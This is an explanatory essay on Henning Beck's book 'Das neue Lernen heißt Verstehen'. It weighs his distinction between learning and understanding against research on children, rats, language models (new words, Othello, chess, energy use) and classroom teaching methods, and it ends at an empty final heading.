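# Henning Beck's "Das neue Lernen heißt Verstehen": Human Understanding and Machine Learning

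## What does Beck mean by understanding, and how does it differ from learning?

Henning Beck is a German neuroscientist and popular science author. In his book *Das neue Lernen heißt Verstehen* (roughly, "the new learning means understanding"), he argues that learned facts fade while understanding lasts and is the real strength of human thought. Beck studied biochemistry in Tübingen and completed a doctorate in neuroscience there in 2012. According to London Speaker Bureau's profile *Henning Beck*, he also won that year's German championship in the science slam, a contest in which researchers explain their work to a lay audience. He now lectures on brain research, and one of his standard talks is titled "Are you learning or understanding already?"

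Ullstein published the 272-page *Das neue Lernen heißt Verstehen* on 28 February 2020. The book is for general readers. Barnes & Noble lists 14 years as the age for the e-book, and in a description carried by the e-book and audiobook service Nextory, the publisher promises help at school, in companies and in daily life. The description opens with a student who crams the night before an exam and has forgotten everything two weeks later.

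The description then makes its central claim with a German pun on *lernen* (to learn) and *verlernen* (to lose something one could once do). According to the description, people can "ver-lernen" whatever they have learned, and only those who have understood how things connect can store knowledge permanently. Elsewhere Beck adds that people who have understood something can use it in situations that nobody prepared them for. The distinction is therefore about both how long knowledge lasts and whether people can use it in new situations, and the evidence for these two claims is not equally good.

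### Ordinary learning

Beck lays out the biology of what he calls classical learning in an undated handout, *Lernen & Verstehen*. It has four steps:

1. The frontal brain takes in important information, consciously and attentively.
2. The hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each half of the brain, stores that information for the time being.
3. During sleep the hippocampus reactivates the most important information of the day and presents it to the cortex, the brain's large outer layer.
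4. The cortex changes its architecture in response, which makes the information easier to retrieve next time.

New knowledge is now stored in the structure of the brain, but Beck says it becomes permanent only if people use it constantly. Crammed material doesn't last because students have no further use for it after the exam.

Beck says more about which memories are stored long term in an earlier book, *Irren ist nützlich* ("Erring Is Useful", 2017). He compares the hippocampus to a changing room in a clothes shop, where the brain tries on a possible memory for seconds or hours. During sleep at the latest, the brain checks whether the memory merits long-term storage. It must differ clearly from earlier experience and promise some benefit, because rebuilding the connections between nerve cells takes energy.

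Most things fail that check, including things people see every day. Beck cites an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which only one of 85 participants could draw the Apple logo correctly at the first attempt, and fewer than half could pick it out from slightly altered versions. Beck concludes that memory for a thing weakens the more often we meet it, which seems to conflict with the handout's advice to use knowledge constantly. The two are consistent only if seeing something is different from using knowledge of it. Nobody needs to know which side of the apple the bite is on to recognise a phone, so people can see the logo for years without using that detail.

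Beck sees forgetting details as a strength. Adults who think back to their first day at school usually remember one or two striking images and have lost the rest, and Beck holds that the brain sacrifices such details to keep the larger pattern. In his account, understanding is therefore more like what remains, and stays usable, after the details are gone, and it has no separate organ or store.

### What understanding adds

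In an undated Munich Re interview, *The brain works with 20 watts*, Beck describes understanding as working out what a piece of information relates to, then abstracting from it to relate it to other things. He argues that people could use the word "Brexit" after hearing it once because they understood the idea behind it. Someone who has merely learned the word can repeat that it means Britain's departure from the European Union, but someone who has understood it can also work out what "Frexit" means on first hearing it.

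Concepts make this possible. A concept is a mental category or idea that covers many cases, including ones a person has never met. In an interview with the magazine of TÜV Nord, a German inspection company (*The brain*, 2016), Beck says that a chair is more than a seat with four legs and a backrest. A list of those features would exclude the beanbag, though most people would still offer one to a guest as a seat.

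In the same interview, Beck gives his favourite evidence, a neighbour's two-year-old son who looked up in the hallway and said, "Oh, a smoke detector." Beck doubts that the parents had shown him 100,000 of them, a jab at the way computers learned to recognise pictures. The boy understood what a smoke detector was after seeing one once. Beck calls this kind of understanding "fast mapping" and wonders how the brain makes a connection "that it never ever forgets".

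Psychologists have studied fast mapping for almost fifty years, and they mean something more modest by it. Carey and Bartlett described the founding experiment in *Acquiring a Single New Word* (1978). They used "chromium" as a name for olive green and tried to keep the children from noticing that they were learning anything. In a pilot with fourteen three- and four-year-olds, a nursery school teacher setting up for snacks might take a child aside, mention two trays, and ask for "the chromium one. Not the red one, the chromium one." Any child who knew the word "red" could fetch the correct tray, so doing so proved little. The experiment tested whether the children retained anything about the new word a week later.

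In the larger version, according to the review *Remembering New Words*, eight of 19 three-year-olds showed that they understood the word after seven to ten days, when they had to choose among nine objects. Guessing would have produced about two correct answers if only one object was right. Ten weeks later the children heard the word twice more, and after another seven to ten days, ten of the 19 chose correctly. This is impressive for a word that a teacher had mentioned in passing, but the children did much less well than the boy in the hallway, since more than half failed the first test and almost half failed the second.

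Later work has widened that gap. A child who hears "Look at the quokka" while facing a kangaroo, a koala and one unfamiliar animal will usually pick the unfamiliar one, assuming that each thing has a single name. *Prior Exposure and Toddlers' Sleep-Related Memory for Novel Words* reports that children do this quickly and accurately but perform worse when researchers later test their memory for the words. The paper treats fast mapping as an initial stage, followed by a slower process of retention. *Remembering New Words* notes that much of the research that followed Carey and Bartlett put no delay between teaching and test, so there is much more evidence for quick guessing than for lasting knowledge. Even Carey and Bartlett, according to *Little evidence for Fast Mapping (FM) in adults*, meant only that a child identifies a new word and what it refers to, and picks up some partial knowledge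 of its meaning, but understanding in Beck's sense requires more than that.

Some evidence suggests that people are unusually good at this. In *Fast mapping in hominids*, researchers paired new sounds with new objects for humans, gorillas and orangutans, then played the sounds and measured where each participant looked. Only the humans looked longer at the correct object, and only when the background stayed the same. That restriction is odd for an ability that is supposed to carry over to new settings.

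A colour word is a weak example of a concept. A better one is the principle that a diagonal brace makes a building stable. In *Structural Alignment and Linguistic Contrast Help Children Learn a Key Principle*, experimenters asked children which of two buildings was stronger, without explaining the brace or pointing to it. Children who heard the word "brace" understood the principle better than children who did not, and they still understood it after a delay, though only of a few days. Here, so little instruction did produce something Beck would recognise as understanding, because the children learned a relation between parts that can turn up in any number of buildings.

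### Why prior knowledge matters

"Brexit" was easy because everyone who heard it already knew about Britain, the European Union and exits. In psychology, a schema is an organised body of prior knowledge into which new information can fit. Schemas explain much of what Beck attributes to understanding.

The classic demonstration is by the psychologists John Bransford and Marcia Johnson (1972), in *Contextual Prerequisites for Understanding*. They read people a passage about a procedure that involves arranging things into groups, possibly going elsewhere if facilities are lacking, and not doing too many things at once. Every sentence is in plain English, but the passage is baffling to anyone who doesn't know it is about washing clothes. Listeners who were told the topic beforehand recalled an average of 5.8 of the passage's 18 ideas, compared with 2.8 for those who were never told and 2.7 for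 those who were told only afterward.

The last figure is the most informative because all the listeners already knew how laundry works, and the late group had the topic before they began to recall. The knowledge helped only if it was active while they were listening. This is good evidence for Beck's view that grasping the idea changes what a person retains, but weaker evidence that the memory lasts, because the recall test followed within minutes. Even the listeners who understood the passage failed to recall about two thirds of it.

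In *Schemas and Memory Consolidation* (2007), Dorothy Tse and colleagues studied the question in the brains of rats. Over several weeks, the rats learned to match six flavours to six places in an arena. When they tasted a flavour at the start, more of that food was buried at the matching place. The team then replaced two of the pairs with new ones and gave the rats a single trial with each. A day later, the rats searched in the right places. Rats trained in an arena where the pairings kept changing could not build a stable map, and they did not learn new pairs in this way.

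The experimenters also destroyed the hippocampus in some of the rats. The new memory was lost if they did this three hours after the single trial but survived if they waited 48 hours, which suggests that by then the cortex could support it alone. Researchers had generally expected that shift to take weeks. In terms of Beck's four steps, an existing schema sped up the move from temporary storage to lasting change.

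This is probably the best biological support for Beck's position, but it has two complications. First, if a rat with the right background knowledge can learn quickly from a single case, that ability can't be what distinguishes human thought, and a rat that knows where a flavour is has hardly abstracted an idea. Second, the rats acquired their schema through weeks of repetition, so their fast learning depended on a great deal of earlier learning. The boy in the hallway had also spent two years looking at ceilings, lamps and small plastic boxes before he named the smoke detector, and he had presumably heard the word from someone.

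One-time learning doesn't always require understanding either. Beck tells teachers that positive emotions and surprises can fix information in memory permanently after a single experience, which he explains by saying that the brain's emotional areas are close to the hippocampus. But a person may remember a startling fact for life and never see what follows from it. How well someone can handle a new case is therefore a better sign of understanding than how quickly they learned.

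### Does understanding last?

The hardest finding for Beck comes from adults who had learned their science well. In *Scientific Knowledge Suppresses but Does Not Supplant Earlier Intuitions*, Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel (2012) asked 150 university students to judge 200 statements as true or false, as fast as they could. The statements came from ten fields, including astronomy, evolution and mechanics. On some statements, such as "the Moon goes round the Earth", a child's intuition and the scientific theory agree. On others they conflict. For example, the statement that the Earth goes round the Sun is true but looks false to anyone who watches the sky. In all ten fields, the students were slower and less accurate on the statements where intuition and science conflict.

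People were still slowed down, which suggests that the new idea exists alongside the childhood theory instead of replacing it. They have to hold the old idea back each time the two disagree, even when they have known the right answer since primary school. On this evidence, the publisher's description, as given by Nextory, overstates the effect when it says that real understanding turns our thinking upside down.

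One could read the result as support for Beck, though of an awkward kind. A child's belief that the Sun travels across the sky is a grasped connection. It explains many observations, applies to new days and places, and didn't have to be drilled. By Beck's definition it looks much like understanding, and it has stubbornly persisted. But a belief's persistence is no evidence that it is right, so a teacher who wants understanding because it lasts also has to reckon with misunderstandings that last.

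Shtulman and Valcarcel tested each student only once, so their experiment doesn't show whether the scientific understanding itself fades. There is little reason to think it can't. In Beck's four steps, knowledge enters the cortex by one route and stays there only if it is used, and the steps include no exception for concepts. Many adults once understood why the formula for quadratic equations works and could not now reconstruct the reason. Beck could answer that they never really understood it, but that would make the claim true by definition, and no experiment could then count against it.

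The claim is testable only if researchers measure understanding at the time, by asking people to handle a case they have not seen, and then test the same people again much later. The brace study did roughly this over a few days, and Beck himself extends the result from days to "permanently". The experiments do support the narrower claim that people take in and retain new information better when they can connect it to something they already understand. None of them followed people for years to see how long understanding itself lasts without use.

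## How does Beck say machines learn, and does the contrast still hold?

Beck distinguishes learning from understanding, and he told TÜV Nord in 2016 that computers "can learn, but they can't understand". In the undated Munich Re interview, he says that today's technology covers only a tiny area of human thought, pattern recognition. He supports this with five contrasts between humans and machines, about new words, chess, penguins, energy and rules. These contrasts fit the image-recognition software of the 2010s fairly well, but they are a much poorer fit for language models, which came into wide use only after his book.

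### Ten million pictures of penguins

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories. It contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. People give it labelled pictures. Suppose the first picture shows a penguin. The program multiplies and adds the pixel values and the weights, layer after layer, and produces a guess of 20% penguin, 70% puffin and 10% everything else.

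A formula then turns the guess into an error. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label, which is 1.61 for a guess of 20% and would be 0 for a guess of 100%. The program uses calculus to work out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. On the same picture it might now give 25% to "penguin", for an error of 1.39. The cycle repeats with new pictures millions of times, and nobody gives the program a definition of a penguin. Adjusting a model's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors on example data is called training.

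Beck says that AI needs 10 million images to recognise a penguin. This is a fair description of how such systems began. The neuroinformatician Christoph von der Malsburg recalls in hpd's *Gegenwärtige KI ist nur ein gefährliches Spielzeug in der Hand des Menschen* that the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition took millions of pictures that people had labelled by hand. In July 2026 Barbara Hammer of Bielefeld University still drew much the same contrast in Welt der Physik's *KI lernt anders als Menschen*. She says that a person who has seen a fruit once can recognise it the second time, while the common AI methods need very large data sets. She adds that people who put on sunglasses still recognise what is in a picture, but a program may fail on darkened images because they differ systematically from its training images.

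Both comparisons are between a person with years of visual experience and a network that starts from random numbers. A network already trained on other data does better. Gabriele Lohmann, who works on brain imaging, describes a case in the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *AI doesn't really have a clue what it's doing* (2026). Lohmann's group wanted a program to mark out brain regions in scans from a rare high-field machine, but had scans of only about 100 people. A doctoral student adapted a model already trained on thousands of scans from ordinary machines, and it worked well on the high-field scans.

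A hundred people is still far more examples than one smoke detector. But as with Tse's rats, the fast learning depended on earlier training. Beck is right that machines need far more examples at the start, but wrong to suggest that they need that many for each new thing they learn.

### New words after one hearing

Beck says current computer systems cannot pick up a word the way people pick up "Brexit" in his example. A language model is an AI system trained to predict text, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Its training follows the basic cycle described above, where the example is a stretch of text and the guess is the next word or piece of a word. After training, the model can also use information in the prompt without any change to its internal numbers. Researchers call this in-context learning, and Beck's account of machines does not allow for it.

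An early test appeared within months of his book. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, based it on developmental research, citing Carey and Bartlett's work with children. The researchers showed GPT-3 one to five examples with invented words, then defined another invented word and asked for a sentence using it. For "Gigamuru", a type of Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 produced "I have a Gigamuru that my uncle gave me as a gift" and a remark about playing it at home. It did worse with "to screeg", defined as swinging a sword at something, and wrote that its characters "screeghed at each other" for several minutes and went out for ice cream.

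These examples were hand-picked. *WinoDict* (2022) measured the ability by replacing a key word in reasoning puzzles with an invented word defined in the prompt. GPT-3 and Google's PaLM models scored at least 18 points lower than on the original puzzles, so they could use a new word, but clearly less well than a familiar one.

A more recent study comes closest to a Brexit test. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 real Korean neologisms, dated each one, and checked how 21 models handled words that had appeared after their training data ended. On average, the 13 commercial models correctly defined 11.1% of these words from the word alone and 31.2% when given one sentence that used it. When they had to choose from four options the word that fitted a gap in a sentence, they were right 83.3% of the time.

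So one encounter is often enough for a model to place a new word, but much less often enough for it to explain the word. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model on the definition task, got about half the definitions right after one sentence. Beck's unqualified "cannot" is out of date, but the results don't show that models match people, because Kim and colleagues compared the models with one another and not with Korean speakers. "Brexit" is also an easy example. It keeps enough of "Britain" and "exit" for a listener to guess both, whereas much Korean slang keeps one syllable of each source word, and the models had the most trouble with words of that kind.

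In-context learning also doesn't change the model's weights, so the model loses the new word when the conversation ends unless another part of the software saves it and supplies it again. Beck's contrast therefore holds for permanence, though the three-year-olds in Carey and Bartlett's study often failed to retain their new word too.

The learners differ much more in how much language they need beforehand. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of twelve. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) puts the training text of Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, at about 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At 30,000 words a day, hearing that much would take a person about 821,000 years. The model had about 100,000 times as much language as even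 a twelve-year-old who has heard 84 million words.

*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) offers a possible explanation. Frank fitted a model of vocabulary growth to parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. The model assumes that the odds of a child saying a given word grow in proportion to age raised to a power, κ. If every word a child heard counted equally, κ would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. The estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and even the lowest means that doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may pick up "ibex" from a few mentions at the zoo.

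Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and their κ stayed around 1, meaning that what they had already learned did not make the next word easier to learn. This is the best recent evidence for Beck's side, because it measures the benefit of prior knowledge, and his account of understanding depends on that benefit. But it rests on a statistical fit and on GPT-2, a design from 2019. It also measures learning during training, whereas the rapid learning in today's models happens in the prompt.

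Models trained on only as much language as a child hears don't do well in other respects either. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of videos from individual children's lives. As the data grew, these models improved acceptably on grammar, but they improved less on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on synthetic text. The transcripts contained only speech, while the children had also seen and handled the things people were talking about.

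### Does a chess program know what chess is?

Beck makes two claims about chess. The first is that a program gives the best answer because someone has told it what the best answer is. This was not true of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's 2017 program, which was given the rules but not shown any good moves. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) recounts that AlphaZero learned purely by playing against itself and surpassed the strongest engines that evaluated positions using rules written by people.

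His second claim, that no computer knows what a pawn or a king is, or that chess is a game, is harder to test. Othello, a simpler board game, has become the standard test case for such knowledge. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a small relative of GPT only on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. The model learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers could read the position of the discs from its internal activity. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. A program that only matched surface patterns in the moves would have no obvious need to represent the board.

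But a model can contain information and make little use of it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models use the board when they learn a new task. If two games lead to the same board, a model that uses the board should give them the same answer in any new task about it. If the boards differ, the answers should usually differ too. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second after training on Othello games. A transformer without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on the game therefore did not make the model better at using the board in new tasks, and it lowered the second score. When models were trained to reproduce the board itself, they often got discs wrong but produced a position with the same legal moves, keeping only as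 much of the board as the original task required.

The same team's experiment with planets tests something closer to what Beck means by understanding. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of orbits, and it predicted positions almost perfectly. Then they trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, that force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The model's answers implied a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems, all nonsensical. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a single mass. Beck would not be convinced that a student who predicted every orbit but gave that formula had understood gravity.

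The failure was partly due to design choices. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, noticed that Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins without giving the network any initial information about which bins were neighbours. Liu's team used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training so that small errors would not pile up. The transformer then learned to fit ellipses, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done. When they also restricted it to the last few positions, it could no longer extend a long curve, and it formed an internal representation of Newton's forces. Networks of this kind can therefore get from a pattern to the law behind it, but here people who already knew the law chose the restriction that led to it.

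Language models have meanwhile become much better at chess. *ChessQA* (2025) describes the leading models of the time as routinely failing even simple chess tasks. A year later, Bhaskar and colleagues estimated a rating of 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their own system, which connects a chess engine to a small language model, reached 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 in fast online games. It also explains its moves in English, including why the alternatives are worse. This result challenges Beck's claim that no computer knows what a pawn is, although a sensible explanation of a strong move doesn't prove that the stated reason produced the move.

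Another reason for caution about explanations is that a model can define a concept correctly and still fail to use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. They misjudged whether an example fitted the concept about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then acknowledged that they didn't.

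Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand in a small number of predictable ways, so anyone who can define a haiku can be trusted to recognise one. Beck would surely dispute this, since he calls reciting a definition mere learning. If he is right, people also often fail to apply what they can state, and the models are unusual only in how wide that gap is.

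All seven models are now old, but the gap still appears in some tests. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared questions about what a character in a story believes with questions about what follows from that belief. On one set of stories, a Llama model scored 99.4% on the first kind and 27.5% on the second. On another set, the gap was below 9 points for every model, and accuracy partly recovered when the researchers changed how they asked. Because the results depend so much on the test, they are poor support for a general conclusion either way.

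### Twenty watts

Beck says that the brain runs on 20 watts, while AI needs whole data centres to recognise a penguin. This comparison doesn't separate the energy used to train a model from the energy used to run it. A company trains a model once for millions of users, but every child has to start again, and a brain running at 20 watts uses about 3,200 kilowatt-hours in eighteen years. Training was the main concern when ChatGPT appeared, but by 2025 running models took more energy than training them, according to an *MIT Technology Review* analysis quoted in RTInsights' *AI Prompts are Real-Time Energy Pits*.

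Google estimated in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps uses 0.24 watt-hours. A 20-watt brain uses that much in 0.24 ÷ 20 = 0.012 hours, or about 43 seconds. According to IntuitionLabs, a 2026 Microsoft Research study put a typical query at 0.31 watt-hours and a long reasoning answer at 3.91, which is nearly twelve minutes of brain time. If a person would need longer than that to write the same answer, the machine uses less energy to produce it than the person's brain.

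Agents, which work through a task in many steps, have changed the energy comparison between brains and machines. For The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather logged eight weeks of work with a coding agent and estimated that it used about 150 watt-hours per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290. A brain uses that much in seven and a half hours. The total, around 170 kilowatt-hours, was about six times what Hausfather's brain would have used over the same weeks, sleep included. Whether this is wasteful depends on how much thinking a prompt replaces. If it replaces a working day of thought, brain and machine use about the same energy, but if it replaces ten minutes, the brain is 45 times as efficient.

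Beck's remark about nuclear power plants holds up better today than his penguin example. The Climate Brink cites estimates that AI data centres could take around 12% of US electricity by 2030. But energy use doesn't show whether a system understands anything. A system could use a great deal of energy and still grasp an idea, while a pocket calculator uses almost none and understands nothing.

### Breaking the rules

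Beck's last contrast is that computers follow rules, whereas people can break them and set new ones. He told TÜV Nord that this rules out machine creativity "by definition", because creativity means breaking rules. Under that definition, no machine's invention could count as creative. But he also made a testable claim, that people develop new ideas and computers do not.

A counterexample had appeared six months before. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier Google DeepMind program that played the board game Go, faced Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to professional commentators. The program had estimated the chance that a human would play it at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals later studied the move. The move also undermines Beck's definition of creativity, because it was a new idea that obeyed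 the rules of Go.

The part of Beck's point that still holds is about initiative. People chose Go and wanted the program to win. Beck said he would not worry until a computer took up World of Warcraft on its own because it was more fun than chess. Kim and colleagues tested something similar by putting four copies of a model in a simulated online community that had something to talk about but no name for it. When the groups were simply left to converse, they settled on a new word in only 8 to 24% of sessions. When the researchers added detailed characters and a neutral sentence about how Korean forms words, the groups did so in 88 to 94%. The models could coin words but mostly didn't until something in the prompt pointed them toward it.

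### The dispute over the word "understand"

Experts who know all this still disagree about whether language models understand. Lohmann, in the interview with the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, finds the models' suggestions surprisingly good but says there is no real understanding behind them, because the models calculate statistically which word is likely to come next. But Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in 2023 that a model has to understand the sentences to predict the next word really well.

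Lohmann is also building a new test of logical thinking and expects it to be quite a while before an AI masters it. Such a test can show whether a model reaches a valid conclusion that is new to it, just as other tests have shown whether it uses a new word correctly or applies the law of gravity to a new task. But a model that passed would still be calculating the next word. Passing could therefore count as understanding only if calculating the next word does not rule understanding out.

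*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) takes the second course and points out that understanding often means knowing how to do something. Von der Malsburg asks for more than know-how in the hpd interview, where he defines intelligence as the successful pursuit of goals in changing circumstances and says that current AI has no fixed goals of its own, while any squirrel does. Someone who thinks understanding requires such goals will deny that a language model understands, whatever its scores.

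Beck's own definition of understanding leaves less room for this. He defines it as being able to apply an idea to new cases, so the evidence for it, in a machine or a pupil, is performance on new cases. By that standard, current models understand some things but fail at related things that a person would expect them to manage too, and what they understand and where they fail have changed from year to year.

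## What does Beck want from teaching, and does the evidence support it in an age of AI?

If understanding means being able to handle new cases, schools should prepare pupils for cases that no teacher has shown them. Beck turns this into practical advice in the handout where he explains the biology of learning. He cites no studies there, but psychologists have tested several of his recommendations for decades.

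### A lesson in Beck's style

Beck writes that good learning begins with a question, a puzzle or a secret, so that people know what they are learning for. He wants teachers to focus on the underlying concept instead of having pupils memorise data. He thinks pupils can recognise the concept only if they have time to digest the material, so teachers should also plan regular breaks. He calls learning with such breaks "spaced learning" and prefers it to learning in one block.

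Beck thinks teachers cannot give pupils motivation. It develops by itself in the right surroundings, so teachers should mainly try not to destroy it. He argues that rewards undermine mental performance and destroy inner drive, since people already want to improve, develop freely and earn respect for it. Lessons should alternate between free exploration, concentrated work and pressure, such as exams. He compares well-taught knowledge to a present that is not too easy to unwrap and contains a surprise. Teacher and pupils should unwrap it together, with as little hierarchy as possible, in a context where they can use what they find.

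An invented lesson shows how these pieces might fit together. A teacher puts a block of ice on one plate and the same weight of crushed ice on another, and asks which will melt first and why. After guessing, each pupil gets eight sugar cubes. The separate cubes have 8 × 6 = 48 faces, but when the pupils stack them into one larger cube, only 24 are on the outside, so the same amount of sugar has half the surface. Warmth enters ice through its surface, so the block melts more slowly. After a break, the pupils work out why small pieces of potato cook faster than whole ones. A week later, the teacher asks without warning why a newborn baby cools down faster than an adult. The class has not discussed babies before, and there is no prize for the right answer.

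### Breaks between study sessions

Spacing is the best-supported part of Beck's advice. *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, 2006) covers 317 experiments in which people learned verbal material, such as word lists, word pairs or facts, and later had to recall it. In 271 comparisons with equal total study time, people recalled an average of 47.3% when they studied an item on separate occasions and 36.7% when they studied it in one uninterrupted stretch. Spacing had no effect or a negative one in only 12 of these comparisons.

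Spacing helped more in experiments with a long wait before the test. It raised recall from 41.2% to 50.1% when the test came within a minute, and from 32.8% to 62.2% when it came 8 to 30 days later, although only six comparisons covered that longer period. The best gap between sessions also depends on when the test is. For a test one day after the last session, lengthening the gap by a day added 17.5 percentage points on average, while lengthening it by 1 to 15 minutes added only 6.4. Gaps can also be too long. *The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning* (Mawson and Kang, 2025) cites research suggesting a gap of about 10 to 20% of the time the learner has to remember the material, or three to six days for an exam 30 days after the last session.

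Much of this evidence comes from conditions unlike a school timetable. Cepeda and colleagues count a gap of one second as spacing, and about 80% of their comparisons between shorter and longer gaps tested people within a day. Recalling word pairs is also what Beck calls learning, and he wants schools to aim higher. An earlier review by Moss (1996), which Cepeda and colleagues summarise, found that spacing helped in more than 80% of studies of verbal information and of motor skills, but in only a third of studies of intellectual skills such as mathematical computation. Half of the studies of intellectual skills found no effect. The evidence for spacing is therefore strongest for the kind of memorising that Beck considers the lesser goal.

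Mawson and Kang's evidence is closer to school practice, because they included only classroom studies that used curriculum material and left at least a day between sessions. The 22 reports that qualified covered more than 3,000 learners. Spacing improved results by 0.54 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.77). If scores follow a bell curve, an average pupil who spaced the work would do better than about 70% of those who did it in one block. But this result, too, is mainly about retention. In two of the studies, Mawson and Kang left out the critical thinking tests and used only the memory tests.

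According to Mawson and Kang, the benefit of spaced learning comes from meeting the same material again, so a break alone is not enough. They excluded some studies in which students learned foreign words over several short sessions but never saw any word twice. Beck describes spaced learning as mixing information with breaks, which could be misread to mean that the breaks are sufficient. In the ice lesson, the break matters less than the potatoes and the baby, which make the pupils return to the idea.

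Pupils may not enjoy spaced learning, either. Greving and Richter (2019), in *Distributed Learning in the Classroom*, had 191 seventh-graders read a text twice, back to back or a week apart. Those who reread it at once did better on a test four minutes later. Those who waited a week read more slowly the second time, expected to have learned less and reported being less focused. This is awkward for Beck, who tells teachers above all to avoid demotivating people. A teacher who follows his advice on spacing has to persuade pupils to keep using a method that feels worse and can lead to lower scores on an early test.

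### Recalling facts and understanding them

Beck contrasts memorising data with recognising the concept behind them. In *Retrieval Practice Produces More Learning than Elaborative Studying with Concept Mapping*, Karpicke and Blunt (2011) compared a method that seems closer to memorising with one closer to Beck's approach. Some students practised retrieval by putting a science text away and writing down what they could remember. Others drew a concept map, a diagram of the ideas in the text and the links between them. The students who practised retrieval did better on a later test, even on questions that required them to draw inferences.

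The result counts against judging a lesson by how much it looks like thinking. Drawing links between ideas produced less understanding than writing down what one remembers, even though it seems closer to understanding. This doesn't support rote learning, because someone who reconstructs a scientific explanation from memory, unlike someone reciting dates, has to work out what follows from what.

The finding also justifies exams better than Beck does. The handout presents them as a phase of pressure that should alternate with play. If recalling something strengthens the memory of it, a test is also a way of learning, and it can work without grades or fear. The question about the baby is such a test, because pupils have to remember what they learned from the sugar cubes before they can apply it.

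Knowing facts also helps pupils understand the next lesson, as Bransford and Johnson's laundry experiment suggests. Mawson and Kang similarly argue that pupils in modern classrooms built around rich, complex tasks still need to remember the key knowledge when a task requires it. Beck is right that a list of facts is a poor final goal, but pupils who remember few facts have little to connect a new idea to.

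### Rewards

Beck claims that rewards destroy people's inner drive and undermine mental performance. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

Psychologists call the drive to do something for its own sake intrinsic motivation, and often measure it by whether people continue a task when they are free to stop. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, combined 128 studies and found that rewards reduced it by 0.40 standard deviations when given for taking part, 0.36 when given for finishing and 0.28 when given for doing well. These losses are moderate, so rewards weakened motivation but did not destroy it. People's self-reported interest fell less, by 0.15 for taking part and 0.17 for finishing. Positive feedback increased motivation, so teachers who avoid prizes can still use praise.

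This result was controversial. An earlier meta-analysis by Cameron and Pierce (1994) had concluded that the harm was minimal and largely unimportant for schools. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, replied that the earlier analysis was seriously flawed and its conclusions incorrect. By 2014, researchers had conducted nine meta-analyses of the question.

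Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014) thought this debate had neglected the practical question of how well people perform. Their *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* combined data on 212,468 people from schools, workplaces and physical activities. The correlation between intrinsic motivation and performance was between 0.21 and 0.45, which corresponds to about 4 to 20% of the differences in performance between people. Intrinsic motivation still predicted performance when people also received incentives, though less strongly when the incentives depended directly on performance. It predicted the quality of people's work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted the quantity. Cerasoli and colleagues concluded that incentives and intrinsic motivation are not necessarily opposed.

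This contradicts Beck's second claim as he states it. Rewards don't generally undermine performance, and Cerasoli and colleagues cite two earlier meta-analyses in which financial incentives were associated with higher performance. His advice fits work where quality matters more than quantity, which includes most of what he means by understanding. But correlations can't show that enjoyment improves performance, because people may also come to enjoy what they are already good at.

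Cerasoli and colleagues also point out that most of the evidence for harm comes from tasks that people enjoyed from the start. Paying a child who loves drawing for pictures could reduce that enjoyment, but a child who finds fractions dull has much less enjoyment to lose and might practise for a small reward. Beck also lists social respect for getting better among people's needs, which further complicates his position because Cerasoli and colleagues count praise and recognition as incentives, along with money and grades.

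### Beck's view of AI in 2026

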